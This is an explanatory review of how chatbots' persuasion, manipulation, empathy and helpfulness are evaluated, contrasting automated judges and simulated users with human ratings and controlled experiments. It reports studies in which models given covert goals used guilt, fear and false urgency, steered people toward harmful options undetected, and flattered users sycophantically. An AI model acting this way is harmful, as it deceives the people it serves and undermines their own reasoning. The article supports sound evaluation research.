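# Automated Judges and Measured Human Effects in Evaluations of AI Persuasion, Manipulation, Empathy and Helpfulness

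## Automated scores, human ratings and measured effects

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. People now use chatbots for advice, argument and consolation as well as for coding and arithmetic, so developers and researchers also test how persuasive, manipulative, empathetic or helpful they are. They usually do this by running a large number of conversations and scoring them.

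Anyone can check a sum by reading it, but whether a reply persuaded or helped someone depends on how it affected them, and many tests involve no human reader. An automated score, a human rating and a measured change in a person can all be labelled "empathy", for example, even though they measure quite different things.

### Automated judges and simulated users

An automated judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to score another model's output. The prompt contains the text, a scale that defines each score, and sometimes a few worked examples. The judge returns a number or a label, often with a short reason. The researcher can also give the judge two replies and ask which is better. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used judges. In 42 of them the judge scored one reply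 at a time, and in 7 it compared pairs of replies.

A judge can also work from a checklist. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark each chatbot reply for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency. The share of replies with at least one cue gives the model's propensity, meaning how often it uses such tactics. The researchers needed human participants to separately measure efficacy, which is how far the conversation changes what people believe or do.

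An evaluation with several turns of conversation also needs someone to write the user's messages. A simulated user is a second language model that does this. The researcher gives it a brief, for example that it is a customer who wants to change a flight and will not pay more than a certain amount, and it writes the customer's messages until the conversation ends. Developers often combine simulated users with judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, one model probes the model under test in an invented scenario, writing the user's messages where the scenario calls for them. Another model scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy, which the company defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition".

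Simulated users behave somewhat differently from people, which affects results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulated users, with the same chatbot answering. The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to be politer, give more of the necessary details at the start and complain less when something went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well.

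Developers still have good reasons to use these tools, most obviously price and speed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used a judge to score 480 responses because scoring them all by hand was impractical, and that is far fewer than Anthropic's thousands of sessions. A developer can also repeat the same scenarios, with the same judge, on every new version of a model. Testing without human participants also lets developers study how a chatbot treats a suicidal user, or whether it can talk someone into a bad investment, without putting anyone at risk.

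Automated judges may be slightly less repeatable than they seem, because the company behind a judge can update the model. None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed checked whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time.

### Observers, recipients and outcomes

People can take part in a test as observers or recipients. Observers rate a reply or conversation meant for someone else, often on the same scale as the automated judge. Recipients rate how helpful or caring their own conversation felt. Observer ratings are cheaper to collect because many people can read the same transcript, but observers don't know what the recipient knew or felt and didn't say.

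A measured outcome is a change in what a participant believes, does, decides or feels, compared with a control group. Measuring it requires a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to talk to the chatbot or to get something else, such as a page of static information, so that a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the chatbot. A field experiment is one that runs while people go about their ordinary lives.

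Researchers commonly report such differences in two forms. One is the effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages, often expressed in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). If distress is scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the chatbot group ends 4 points below the control group, the effect size is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2.

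An odds ratio suits yes-or-no outcomes. It divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a value of 1.0 means no effect. If 60 of 100 people sign a petition after talking to a chatbot, the odds of signing are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 50 of 100 sign in the control group, the odds are 1.0. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1.0, or 1.5. The share of people who signed rose from 50% to 60%, so people were 20% more likely to sign, not 50% more likely, as an odds ratio of 1.5 might suggest.

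An invented exchange illustrates how the methods differ. Dana tells a chatbot that she has decided to stop speaking to her sister, who forgot her birthday. The chatbot replies that her hurt makes complete sense, that a sister who cared would have remembered, and that Dana deserves better people around her.

| Method | What goes into the record |
|---|---|
| Automated judge with an empathy scale | 5 out of 5, with the reason that the reply names the user's feeling and accepts it |
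| Automated judge with a list of manipulative cues | "Maligning another person": present |
| Simulated user | A different conversation. A model with the brief "your sister forgot your birthday" writes a tidy complaint and thanks the chatbot, and a judge scores the transcript |
| Observer rating | 4 out of 5 for empathy, the average of three readers |
| Recipient rating | 5 out of 5; Dana felt heard |
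| Measured outcome | One line of data: chatbot group, distress 62 on the day and 66 two weeks later |

Two judges with different scales can both score this reply correctly and still give opposite impressions of it. The last row is the easiest to misread, because Dana's distress rose by four points but might have risen by ten without the chatbot. Measuring the chatbot's effect requires data from many people, including some who never saw it.

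### Four steps from a score to ordinary life

A developer who reads a judge's score as a fact about users relies on a chain of four agreements:

1. The judge agrees with human observers.
2. The observers agree with the recipient.
3. The recipient's rating agrees with the recipient's measured outcome.
4. The outcome in the study agrees with the outcome in ordinary life.

Most published checks measure agreement between the automated judge and human observers, usually with one of two statistics. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 0.4, one set accounts for only 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in the other. Correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that scores every item exactly one point above the human rating still has a correlation of 1.0 with those ratings.

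Cohen's kappa measures how much raters agree on labels beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, the author scored 50 responses without seeing the judge's scores and matched the judge on 90% of them, which gave a kappa of 0.786. Kappa is lower than the raw figure because two raters who each favour certain scores will often agree by chance. Working back from the formula, we get a chance agreement of about 53% in this case. The correction matters most for rare behaviour. If 5% of replies contain a manipulative cue, a judge that always answers "absent" agrees with a perfect human reader on 95% of replies but has a kappa of zero.

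*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Automated judges appeared in 46% of the 2025 papers and human evaluation in 43%. Of the 679 papers in the whole set that used an automated judge, only 254 explicitly compared it with human judgments. Agreement was fairly good for overall quality but poor for narrower criteria, with median correlations near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Of the 49 healthcare studies, 13 involved no human experts, and the others involved a median of three. Neither survey is specifically about persuasion or empathy, but both treat validation as agreement with human raters, so they don't cover the other three steps.

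*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how researchers commonly collect expert ratings on a convenient sample, compute agreement with the judge, then set the human ratings aside and rely on the judge for everything else. The agreement can also be misleading. Li and colleagues point out that a judge from the same model family as the chatbot shares its gaps in knowledge, so it will pass errors that neither model can detect. Crowdworkers flag fewer errors in text with an assertive tone, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), so a judge that faithfully reproduces their ratings will also reproduce this bias.

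The difference between observers' and recipients' ratings is harder to isolate, because researchers seldom collect both on the same conversations. Zhou and colleagues compared an automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, directly with the people who had held the conversations. On a scale with only a few options, the judge rated the chatbot's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on average than those people did. Its ratings of whether they would use the chatbot again were also higher than their own. The comparison did not include human observers reading the same transcripts, so it cannot show how much of the gap lies between the judge and observers and how much between observers and recipients.

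Recipients' ratings can also differ from their choices. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists C. Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe a study in which people rated empathetic replies from AI as better than replies from humans, and felt more heard by them, yet still preferred to receive empathy from a human. This preference shows that a high rating is not enough to establish what people want, let alone what does them good, although a choice between sources is not a measure of change in well-being against a control group.

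Study conditions also differ from ordinary life. Akbulut and colleagues measured behaviour as well as belief, for example by asking participants to give up part of a small bonus for a cause. The researchers invented the charities and kept participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. Outside a study, people can look things up, ask a friend, or return to the same chatbot every evening for months. The researchers also deliberately kept the stakes low, because it would be indefensible to induce the real harms that are of most concern.

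Tests with simulated users have a separate problem because they have no human recipient. In one Anthropic test, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training conducted influence campaigns on a simulated social network. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the scores were close to the test's maximum and partly because the targets were simulated. Its definition of that tier depends on factors such as whether a person comes to trust the model and whether a changed belief lasts, and a test on simulated targets cannot measure either.

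### Wrong level, wrong ranking, wrong direction

In the mildest form of disagreement between a score and an effect, the judge's scores are too high or too low, but the better chatbot still ranks first. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between a judge and human raters. The judge's scores averaged 3.85 for work people had produced with OpenAI's GPT models and 3.56 for work produced with Anthropic's Claude models, while three human raters' scores averaged 3.52 and 3.40. Both ranked GPT first, but the judge's scores were further above the human ratings for GPT, so its gap between the families was 0.29 points rather than 0.12. If a judge overrates a weaker chatbot by enough, the ranking will be wrong too.

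An automated judge ranks two chatbots wrongly when it gives the higher score to the one with the smaller benefit. For a developer choosing between two versions of a model, this is much worse than scores that are too high or too low but in the right order. Anthropic treats its own audit scores as useful mainly for comparing models and often hard to interpret in absolute terms. This is sensible, but it works only if the ranking is right.

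A score has the wrong direction when it suggests a benefit but the measured effect is harm, or the reverse. Ratings can't easily reveal this because their scale has no natural zero. A rating of 3 out of 5 for empathy doesn't show whether the user would have been better off with no chatbot, which only a comparison with a control group can establish.

All of these can happen while the judge and the observers agree almost perfectly. Suppose researchers test three chatbots on people in Dana's position. Chatbot A takes the user's side, as in the exchange above. Chatbot B asks what happened and suggests a message to the sister. Chatbot C is brief and rather dry. The judge and the observers score the replies for empathy, and an experiment compares users' distress two weeks later with that of a control group. Positive numbers mean less distress than in the control group. The figures are invented.

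| Chatbot | Judge (1 to 5) | Observers (1 to 5) | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 4.2 | −0.10 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.7 | +0.20 |
| C | 3.1 | 3.0 | +0.10 |

The judge ranks the chatbots A, B, C, but the order by measured effect is B, C, A. Chatbot A, which the judge scores highest, is the only one that leaves people worse off than the control group. Yet the judge's averages correlate above 0.99 with the observers' and are only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher, and a paper reporting that correlation would reasonably call the judge validated. The correlation between score and effect is −0.62, which means little with only three chatbots.

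The judge and the observers agreed: both scored the same text and rewarded the same warm sentences. Neither score reflected what Dana did over the next two weeks. Even a judge that matched the observers exactly would choose chatbot A, so bringing the judge closer to them would not help. To catch the mistake, a developer would have to measure the effect on people at least once, and then work out under what conditions the automated score can serve as a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcome of interest.

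## Manipulation: a study of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a judge's scores with measured outcomes for the same conversations. They had the company's model Gemini 3 Pro try to change people's minds about public policy, investments and health supplements. In the policy conversations, instructing the model to use manipulative cues raised the share of replies with at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in what participants then believed or did.

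### How the experiments worked

The researchers treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and harms them further if it leads them into a bad decision. Propensity measures attempts at manipulation, while efficacy measures every resulting change of mind, including those produced by a good argument. The researchers therefore call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy.

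Each of the nine experiments covered one subject in one country. The participants came from crowd-working platforms, 3,749 of them in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The researchers assigned them at random, in roughly equal numbers, to three conditions:

- In the cue-prompted condition, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues to reach it.
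- In the goal-only condition, the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its prompt also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- In the card condition, participants had no chatbot and turned over cards with short written arguments.

The cards were one-sided too, and each participant in the policy study read six arguments for the same side. The experiments therefore compare a chatbot with something like a partisan leaflet, so a chatbot that was only as persuasive as the cards would appear to have no effect.

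A British participant might have been asked whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. They rated their support from 0 to 100, discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges, and then rated their support again. Participants in the finance study divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Those in the health study chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

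The researchers counted belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. People who began on the opposite side from the model could "flip" by crossing the midpoint. Those who began neutral or on the model's side could "strengthen" their belief by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, if the model opposed a policy, a participant who started at 40 had to finish at 20 or below to count as strengthened. These cut-offs make counting easy but lose some detail, since a move from 49 to 51 can count as a flip while a move from 40 to 21 isn't counted at all.

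Participants also faced two decisions. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, by signing a petition in the policy study or asking to consult a financial or health adviser in the others. The other was whether to use their bonus pay, which they could donate to a campaign group, stake on their chosen investments or give up for a trial of the supplement. They learned only in the debriefing that the groups, funds and supplements were invented.

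### What changed in the participants

The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendices. The odds ratios in brackets compare each chatbot condition with the cards. Bold marks odds ratios whose 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes 1.0.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only | Cue-prompted |
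|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% **(1.39)** | 56% **(1.46)** |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% **(1.83)** | 49% **(2.10)** |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% **(1.25)** | 40% **(1.34)** |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% **(3.53)** | 49% **(4.76)** |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% **(3.05)** | 65% **(3.44)** |
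| Finance: sought advice | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% **(1.38)** | 62% **(1.52)** |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% **(0.73)** | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% **(1.42)** |
| Health: sought advice | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini clearly could change people's minds and sometimes their decisions, but it affected behaviour less than belief. In the policy study, for example, the cue-prompted model reversed the views of 49% of opponents, compared with 31% for the cards, but the share who donated rose only from 12% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance.

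The researchers conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The odds ratios do follow that order, but in good part because the health cards were far more persuasive than the finance cards. The share of people whose belief strengthened after talking to the cue-prompted model was highest in health, at 59%, and lowest in finance, at 49%. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have been more persuasive because they presented them as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

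The comparison between the cue-prompted and goal-only conditions doesn't depend on the cards. Only three of the twelve outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions: strengthened belief in finance (49% against 42%), strengthened belief in health (59% against 50%) and flipped belief in health (55% against 41%). None of the six decisions differed significantly, nor did any outcome in the policy study.

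The extra cues may still have had an effect. For flipped beliefs in the policy study, the data are compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer flips to about 10 points more. The odds ratio was higher in the cue-prompted condition for eleven of the twelve outcomes and equal for the other. The outcomes come from overlapping groups of people, so they aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence. They still suggest that the instruction to manipulate made the model slightly more effective, though the gain was much smaller than the rise in cues.

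Health is the exception, because the goal-only model strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that safety guardrails on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its prompt, which would make the conversation dull. Participants rated the cue-prompted health model more helpful than the goal-only one, at 3.16 against 2.71. So the instruction to manipulate may have worked in health by making the chatbot livelier, rather than through guilt or fear.

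Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more likely to commit themselves, both in principle and with money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool all three conditions, so they describe differences between the samples more than differences in Gemini's effect on them. They are still a reason not to use belief change as a stand-in for behaviour.

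### What the judge counted

The judge checked for eight cues, which the team chose after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Five are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency, false promises and pressure to conform. A sixth, "othering and maligning", means setting up an out-group and attributing bad qualities to it. The seventh is making users doubt their environment, for example by undermining trust in the news, and the eighth is making them doubt their own perception or memory.

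To validate the judge, the researchers assembled 499 model turns from 271 conversations, some synthetic and some from early versions of the experiments. Crowdworkers supplied 5,401 annotations, and outside experts and the team added more. On clear examples, which at least two professors had labelled, the judge's accuracy was 94.8%. Its precision was 0.928 (about 93% of the cues it flagged were present), and its recall was 0.938 (it found about 94% of the cues present).

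The judge did much worse on harder cases. For each cue, the team took up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so the sample had no obvious negatives. Two people labeled each reply. Against those labels, the judge's accuracy was 57.3% and its precision was 0.699.

Domain experts then labelled a small sample of these replies. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which can be read like kappa), was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has a more stable grasp of the cues than laypeople do. That may be true, but 0.15 is very little agreement. If experts and laypeople can't agree on whether a borderline reply appeals to guilt, it isn't clear what a correct count would be.

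Such errors probably don't explain the gap between 8.8% and 30.3%. The judge flagged just 1.9% of replies in simulated policy conversations where the model only had to help the user reach a decision, so it doesn't flag replies indiscriminately. The most common cues in the experiments were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

These rates are per reply, and each person saw several replies. If cues fell at random, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the cue-prompted condition would contain at least one manipulative cue, as would 37% in the goal-only condition. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. Even so, many people in the goal-only condition must have seen a cue, so the experiment compares heavier exposure with lighter exposure, not with no exposure.

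The researchers ran the judge only on the policy conversations, because they had validated it only on that subject. The study therefore has no cue counts for finance and health, the only subjects where the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference.

### Why more cues brought little more change

The most likely reason is that the two versions of Gemini had so much in common. Both argued for one side and hid that they had a goal. Both could also make sound arguments, pick favourable facts and answer objections, none of which is on the list of eight cues. If these methods accounted for most of the persuasion, adding appeals to guilt or fear would not have changed much.

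The researchers also checked whether the presence of each cue in a conversation correlated with the four outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while othering and maligning, and doubt in the environment, correlated with more change in belief. These are the corrected results, which the team produced after finding a data-filtering error in its original analysis. A total that adds appeals to guilt to instances of othering therefore combines cues that had opposite correlations with belief change. Even if a judge counted every cue correctly, the total would be a poor guide to how many people changed their minds.

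The correlations are weak evidence about what any single cue does, because the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 tests, enough for one or two to pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The researchers probably ran fewer, since they left out cues with too few observations.

A bigger problem is that the model chose its cues as the conversation went along. Someone who kept objecting may have drawn more appeals to fear, and would have been hard to persuade anyway. That would produce a negative correlation between appeals to fear and persuasion even if the appeals worked a little. To measure the effect of each cue, researchers would have to assign the cues at random, one at a time.

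Participants' ratings didn't reveal the extra cues either. In the policy study, people rated the cue-prompted model 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the goal-only model 4.25, but they rated the cue-prompted model slightly lower for balance, at 3.50 against 3.70.

The cue count still measures how often the model tries to manipulate, which matters if the attempt is itself wrong. But a developer can't use it to predict how many people the model will sway. The evidence for this comes from one model, in conversations about policy, with outcomes measured immediately afterwards.

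### Simulated participants and cue rates

The team also generated policy conversations between Gemini and four types of simulated participants, which combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance to the model's suggestions.

| Condition | Replies with a cue, real participants | Replies with a cue, simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Cue-prompted | 30.3% | 64.5% |

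The rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants, though the order of the conditions was the same. The researchers attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Some of it may also come from Gemini's instructions, since the team could prompt it to be more adversarial than would have been acceptable with real people. Either way, the simulation would give developers a badly inflated estimate of how often real users encounter these cues.

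### Hidden goals with and without a list of tactics

A year earlier, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, made a similar comparison with 233 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants imagined themselves in three financial situations, such as buying a fitness tracker, or three emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation came with four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

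One version of the chatbot tried to help the participant. A second had a hidden goal of steering the participant to a harmful option. Its prompt awarded it 100 points for one particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three had information about the participant's personality.

After talking to the helpful chatbot, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of financial cases. The rate was 61.4% when the chatbot had the hidden goal, and 59.6% when it had both the hidden goal and the list of tactics. In the emotional situations, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%, respectively. The hidden goal more than doubled the rate in both kinds of situation, and adding the tactics caused no measurable further increase.

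This supports the idea that a chatbot's aim can matter more than recognisable tactics, but several details weaken the evidence. Only 38 people talked to each manipulative version in the financial study, so the tactics could have raised or lowered the rate of harmful switches by more than ten percentage points without the study detecting it. The version without the list of tactics may also have found many of the same methods by itself, because its prompt told it to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities and then select a strategy. The choices were hypothetical, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

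The list of tactics may have made the chatbot's hidden goal easier to notice. In the financial study, 11 of the 38 people who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, against 5 of 38 for the version with only the hidden goal, though these numbers are small. Most people noticed nothing, and between 76% and 87% described the manipulative versions as helpful. These chatbots would have passed an evaluation based on recipients' ratings, and a judge looking for blatant tactics might well have preferred the version with only the hidden goal, which did just as much harm.

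### A study in which the score tracked the effect

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *When LLMs Manipulate*. They gave 120 people twelve tasks each, with replies that appealed to authority, urgency, popular opinion or the common good, and neutral replies for comparison. A program rewrote the replies to be more or less manipulative while keeping the meaning similar, and scored each one for intensity.

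The outcome was a "behavioral vulnerability" index from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.22 for neutral replies and 0.58 for appeals to authority, the strongest of the four types. For appeals to authority, it rose from 0.41 at low intensity to 0.74 at high intensity, and it also rose with intensity for the other types.

This design is better in one respect than the cue correlations in the DeepMind study, because the researchers varied the intensity themselves, so a stubborn participant couldn't provoke more manipulation. The program also aimed for expected persuasive strength, whereas the DeepMind judge counted items on a list. It would be surprising if a score built to predict persuasion were unrelated to it.

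The problem with the index is that it combines whether people followed the chatbot's suggestion with changes in their trust and their emotional reaction. The researchers measured those emotions by running sentiment analysis, an automated method, on participants' written reflections. If stronger wording made people more upset without changing any decisions, the index would still go up. The paper also gives two correlations between intensity and the index, 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The lower figure would mean that intensity accounts for about half of the variation in the index, and the higher one about four fifths.

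Unlike the DeepMind team, Asif and colleagues followed participants for a week. Their measure of how far the effects persisted was 0.61 for appeals to authority, but it was also 0.32 for the neutral replies, which contained no manipulation. The study suggests that a well-built score of manipulative intensity could predict some human reactions, but it doesn't show that such a score predicts decisions.

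### Rankings of models

*CogManip* (2026) used only an automated judge to rank 13 models by how manipulative they were. It scored each model in 1,000 scenarios for 15 manipulative strategies, then added up the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2 ranked as the most manipulative. The total counts every strategy in the same direction, so it is a doubtful measure of efficacy if appeals to guilt are associated with less change in people and othering with more.

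Even as a measure of propensity, a ranking may apply only to the task that produced it. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios without human participants. They used fixed rules instead of a judge. For example, the rules for a sales task compared the model's answers about a product with the product's record, and those for a bargaining task checked whether the model overstated how much it valued something.

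The researchers ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks when the prompt permitted manipulation. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the models. The correlation averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of tasks and was negative for four of them. The most manipulative model in the debate task was the least manipulative in the sales task.

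With only six models, any one of these correlations could easily be far from zero by chance, so the average is more informative than any single pair. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the tasks measure different things. The sales score is the share of misleading or false answers, while the debate score depends on how far the model shifted the beliefs of simulated jurors, which is closer to efficacy than to propensity.

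The causes of manipulation also varied. When models could gain by misrepresenting what they would do, permission and rewards had the most influence on how much they manipulated. When they could gain by distorting facts, the difficulty of the task mattered most, such as how bad a product they had to sell. Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted the pattern for a sixth task, in which the model sorted emails under a hidden instruction to suppress certain topics. A developer who tests a model only as a salesperson could therefore miss what would make it manipulative as an office assistant.

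Sometimes propensity is the right thing to measure on its own. If a model refuses to write propaganda for a terrorist group, it produces no text whose effect on people needs measuring. Google DeepMind (2026) notes that its experiments with people did not test safeguards on topics such as terrorism. Kowal, Timm and colleagues measured how often models agree to argue for harmful positions in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

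## Persuasion: predicting which arguments change minds

Asking a judge whether an argument would change someone's mind is a more direct way to predict persuasion than counting manipulative cues. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight language models this question about real arguments from an online forum, where the recipients had already said which arguments changed their minds. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

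### Eight models and 3,016 pairs of replies

The arguments come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ). Chen and colleagues took 2,262 posts and paired each reply that had earned a delta with a random reply to the same post that had not. They left out deltas that came only after further discussion, so that each remaining delta reflected a single argument.

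Each prompt showed the model one reply, told it that it had written the original post, and asked whether the reply had changed its view. Cohen's kappa between the models' answers and the real deltas ranged from 0.079 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so these values correspond to accuracies of 54% and 59%.

All eight models got between 41% and 46% of the replies wrong, but they erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 accepted the fewest replies and missed 62% of those that had earned a delta. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted the most, missing only 16% of the successful replies but also accepting 75% of the unsuccessful ones. Using these models to estimate how often the replies persuade would give 33% with GLM-4.7 and 80% with Gemini, when the true figure in this sample is 50%.

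Changing the prompt had an equally large effect. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became resistant. Gemini accepted only 20% of the replies, but its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers suspect that sycophancy explains the difference, since a model playing the poster responds directly to the challenger's argument and tends to give in.

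The models also agreed with one another more than with the posters, with pairwise kappas between 0.19 and 0.55. They seem to judge persuasiveness by similar standards, which differ somewhat from people's. The table gives odds ratios relating features of a reply to its success with people and with models. Results in bold remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
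|---|---|---|
| Greater length | **1.46** | **1.36** |
| Links to outside sources | **1.16** | **1.11** |
| Words that differ from those in the post | **1.15** | **0.91** |
| Confident wording, such as "certainly" | **1.07** | 1.01 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | **0.90** |
| Lists or bullet points | 1.06 | **1.05** |

People and models differed most clearly on novelty, which the researchers measured by how little vocabulary the reply shared with the post. Novelty made a reply more likely to succeed with people but less likely to succeed with models. Confident wording helped slightly with people and made no clear difference to models. The researchers also describe the models as more responsive to formatting, but the odds ratios for lists are practically the same for people and models. The models' figure probably reached significance because it pools eight sets of judgements.

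Posters and models also responded differently to emotion and credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of models on average. Replies that combined logic, emotion and an appeal to credibility, such as professional experience, persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models. The result for emotion is uncertain because only about 60 of the 6,032 replies used emotion alone. The combined result is based on about 900 replies, but these may have been longer, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length.

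*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) found that emotional wording usually did not change how convincing people or models judged an argument to be. When it did, it more often made the argument more convincing. The models still matched people poorly on individual arguments, so a model can have roughly the right overall sensitivity to emotion and be wrong about which arguments emotional wording makes more convincing.

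### What a delta does and doesn't measure

A delta is a poster's own report that a reply changed their view. It is closer to a recipient rating than to a measured outcome, because there is no control group and nobody recorded how strongly the poster held the view before or after the reply. A small concession and a complete reversal count the same. Posters are also unusual in having publicly invited others to change their minds.

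The absence of a delta is harder to interpret. As Chen and colleagues point out, the poster may have changed their mind later in the same exchange. The poster may also have never read the reply, or may have already given a delta to someone else who made the same point. A judge that calls such a reply persuasive is scored as wrong, even if the reply would have persuaded most readers.

Mistakes of this kind limit how well any judge can score. If the labels were wrong for a fifth of the replies in each group, a perfect judge would have a kappa of only 0.6. But 41% of the labels would have to be wrong to lower a perfect judge's kappa to GPT-5.5's 0.178, so bad labels probably don't fully explain that score.

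The task may be hard. Chen and colleagues had no human observers guess which replies had earned deltas, so we don't know whether people would beat 59%. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, using votes from an online debating site. Models did about as well as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones and at predicting which arguments would appeal to a person with particular traits. Combined predictions from several models were better than people's.

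If people are also bad at predicting which arguments change minds, the low kappas reflect less badly on the models, but a judge that only matches people would still be little help to a developer who wants to know which of two arguments will change more minds. Observers' predictions would also be a weak standard for validating a judge.

### Anthropic's attempt in 2024

Asking people for their opinion before and after they read an argument avoids some of the problems with deltas. Anthropic did this in a 2024 study with 3,832 participants. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated their support again. The 56 claims were about subjects on which few people have firm views, such as whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's strongest model, shifted opinions about as much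 as arguments by human writers.

Anthropic also tried to automate the study, and found that the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". It suggested that this might be because models overrate their own writing, agree too readily with whatever argument they read, or lack the social understanding that the task requires. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) argued that only attitude change in real people can measure persuasiveness reliably.

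*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) later tested judges on Anthropic's data by pairing arguments for the same claim and asking each judge which one had shifted readers' views more. GPT-4o chose correctly in 54.6% of pairs, GPT-4o-mini in 51.6% and Llama 3 70B in 49.3%.

Noise in the human data may explain some of this. Only three people read each argument, and most of them moved by one point or not at all, so many pairs probably have no reliable winner. But when the researchers kept only pairs with a gap of more than one point, the three judges still scored only about 55%.

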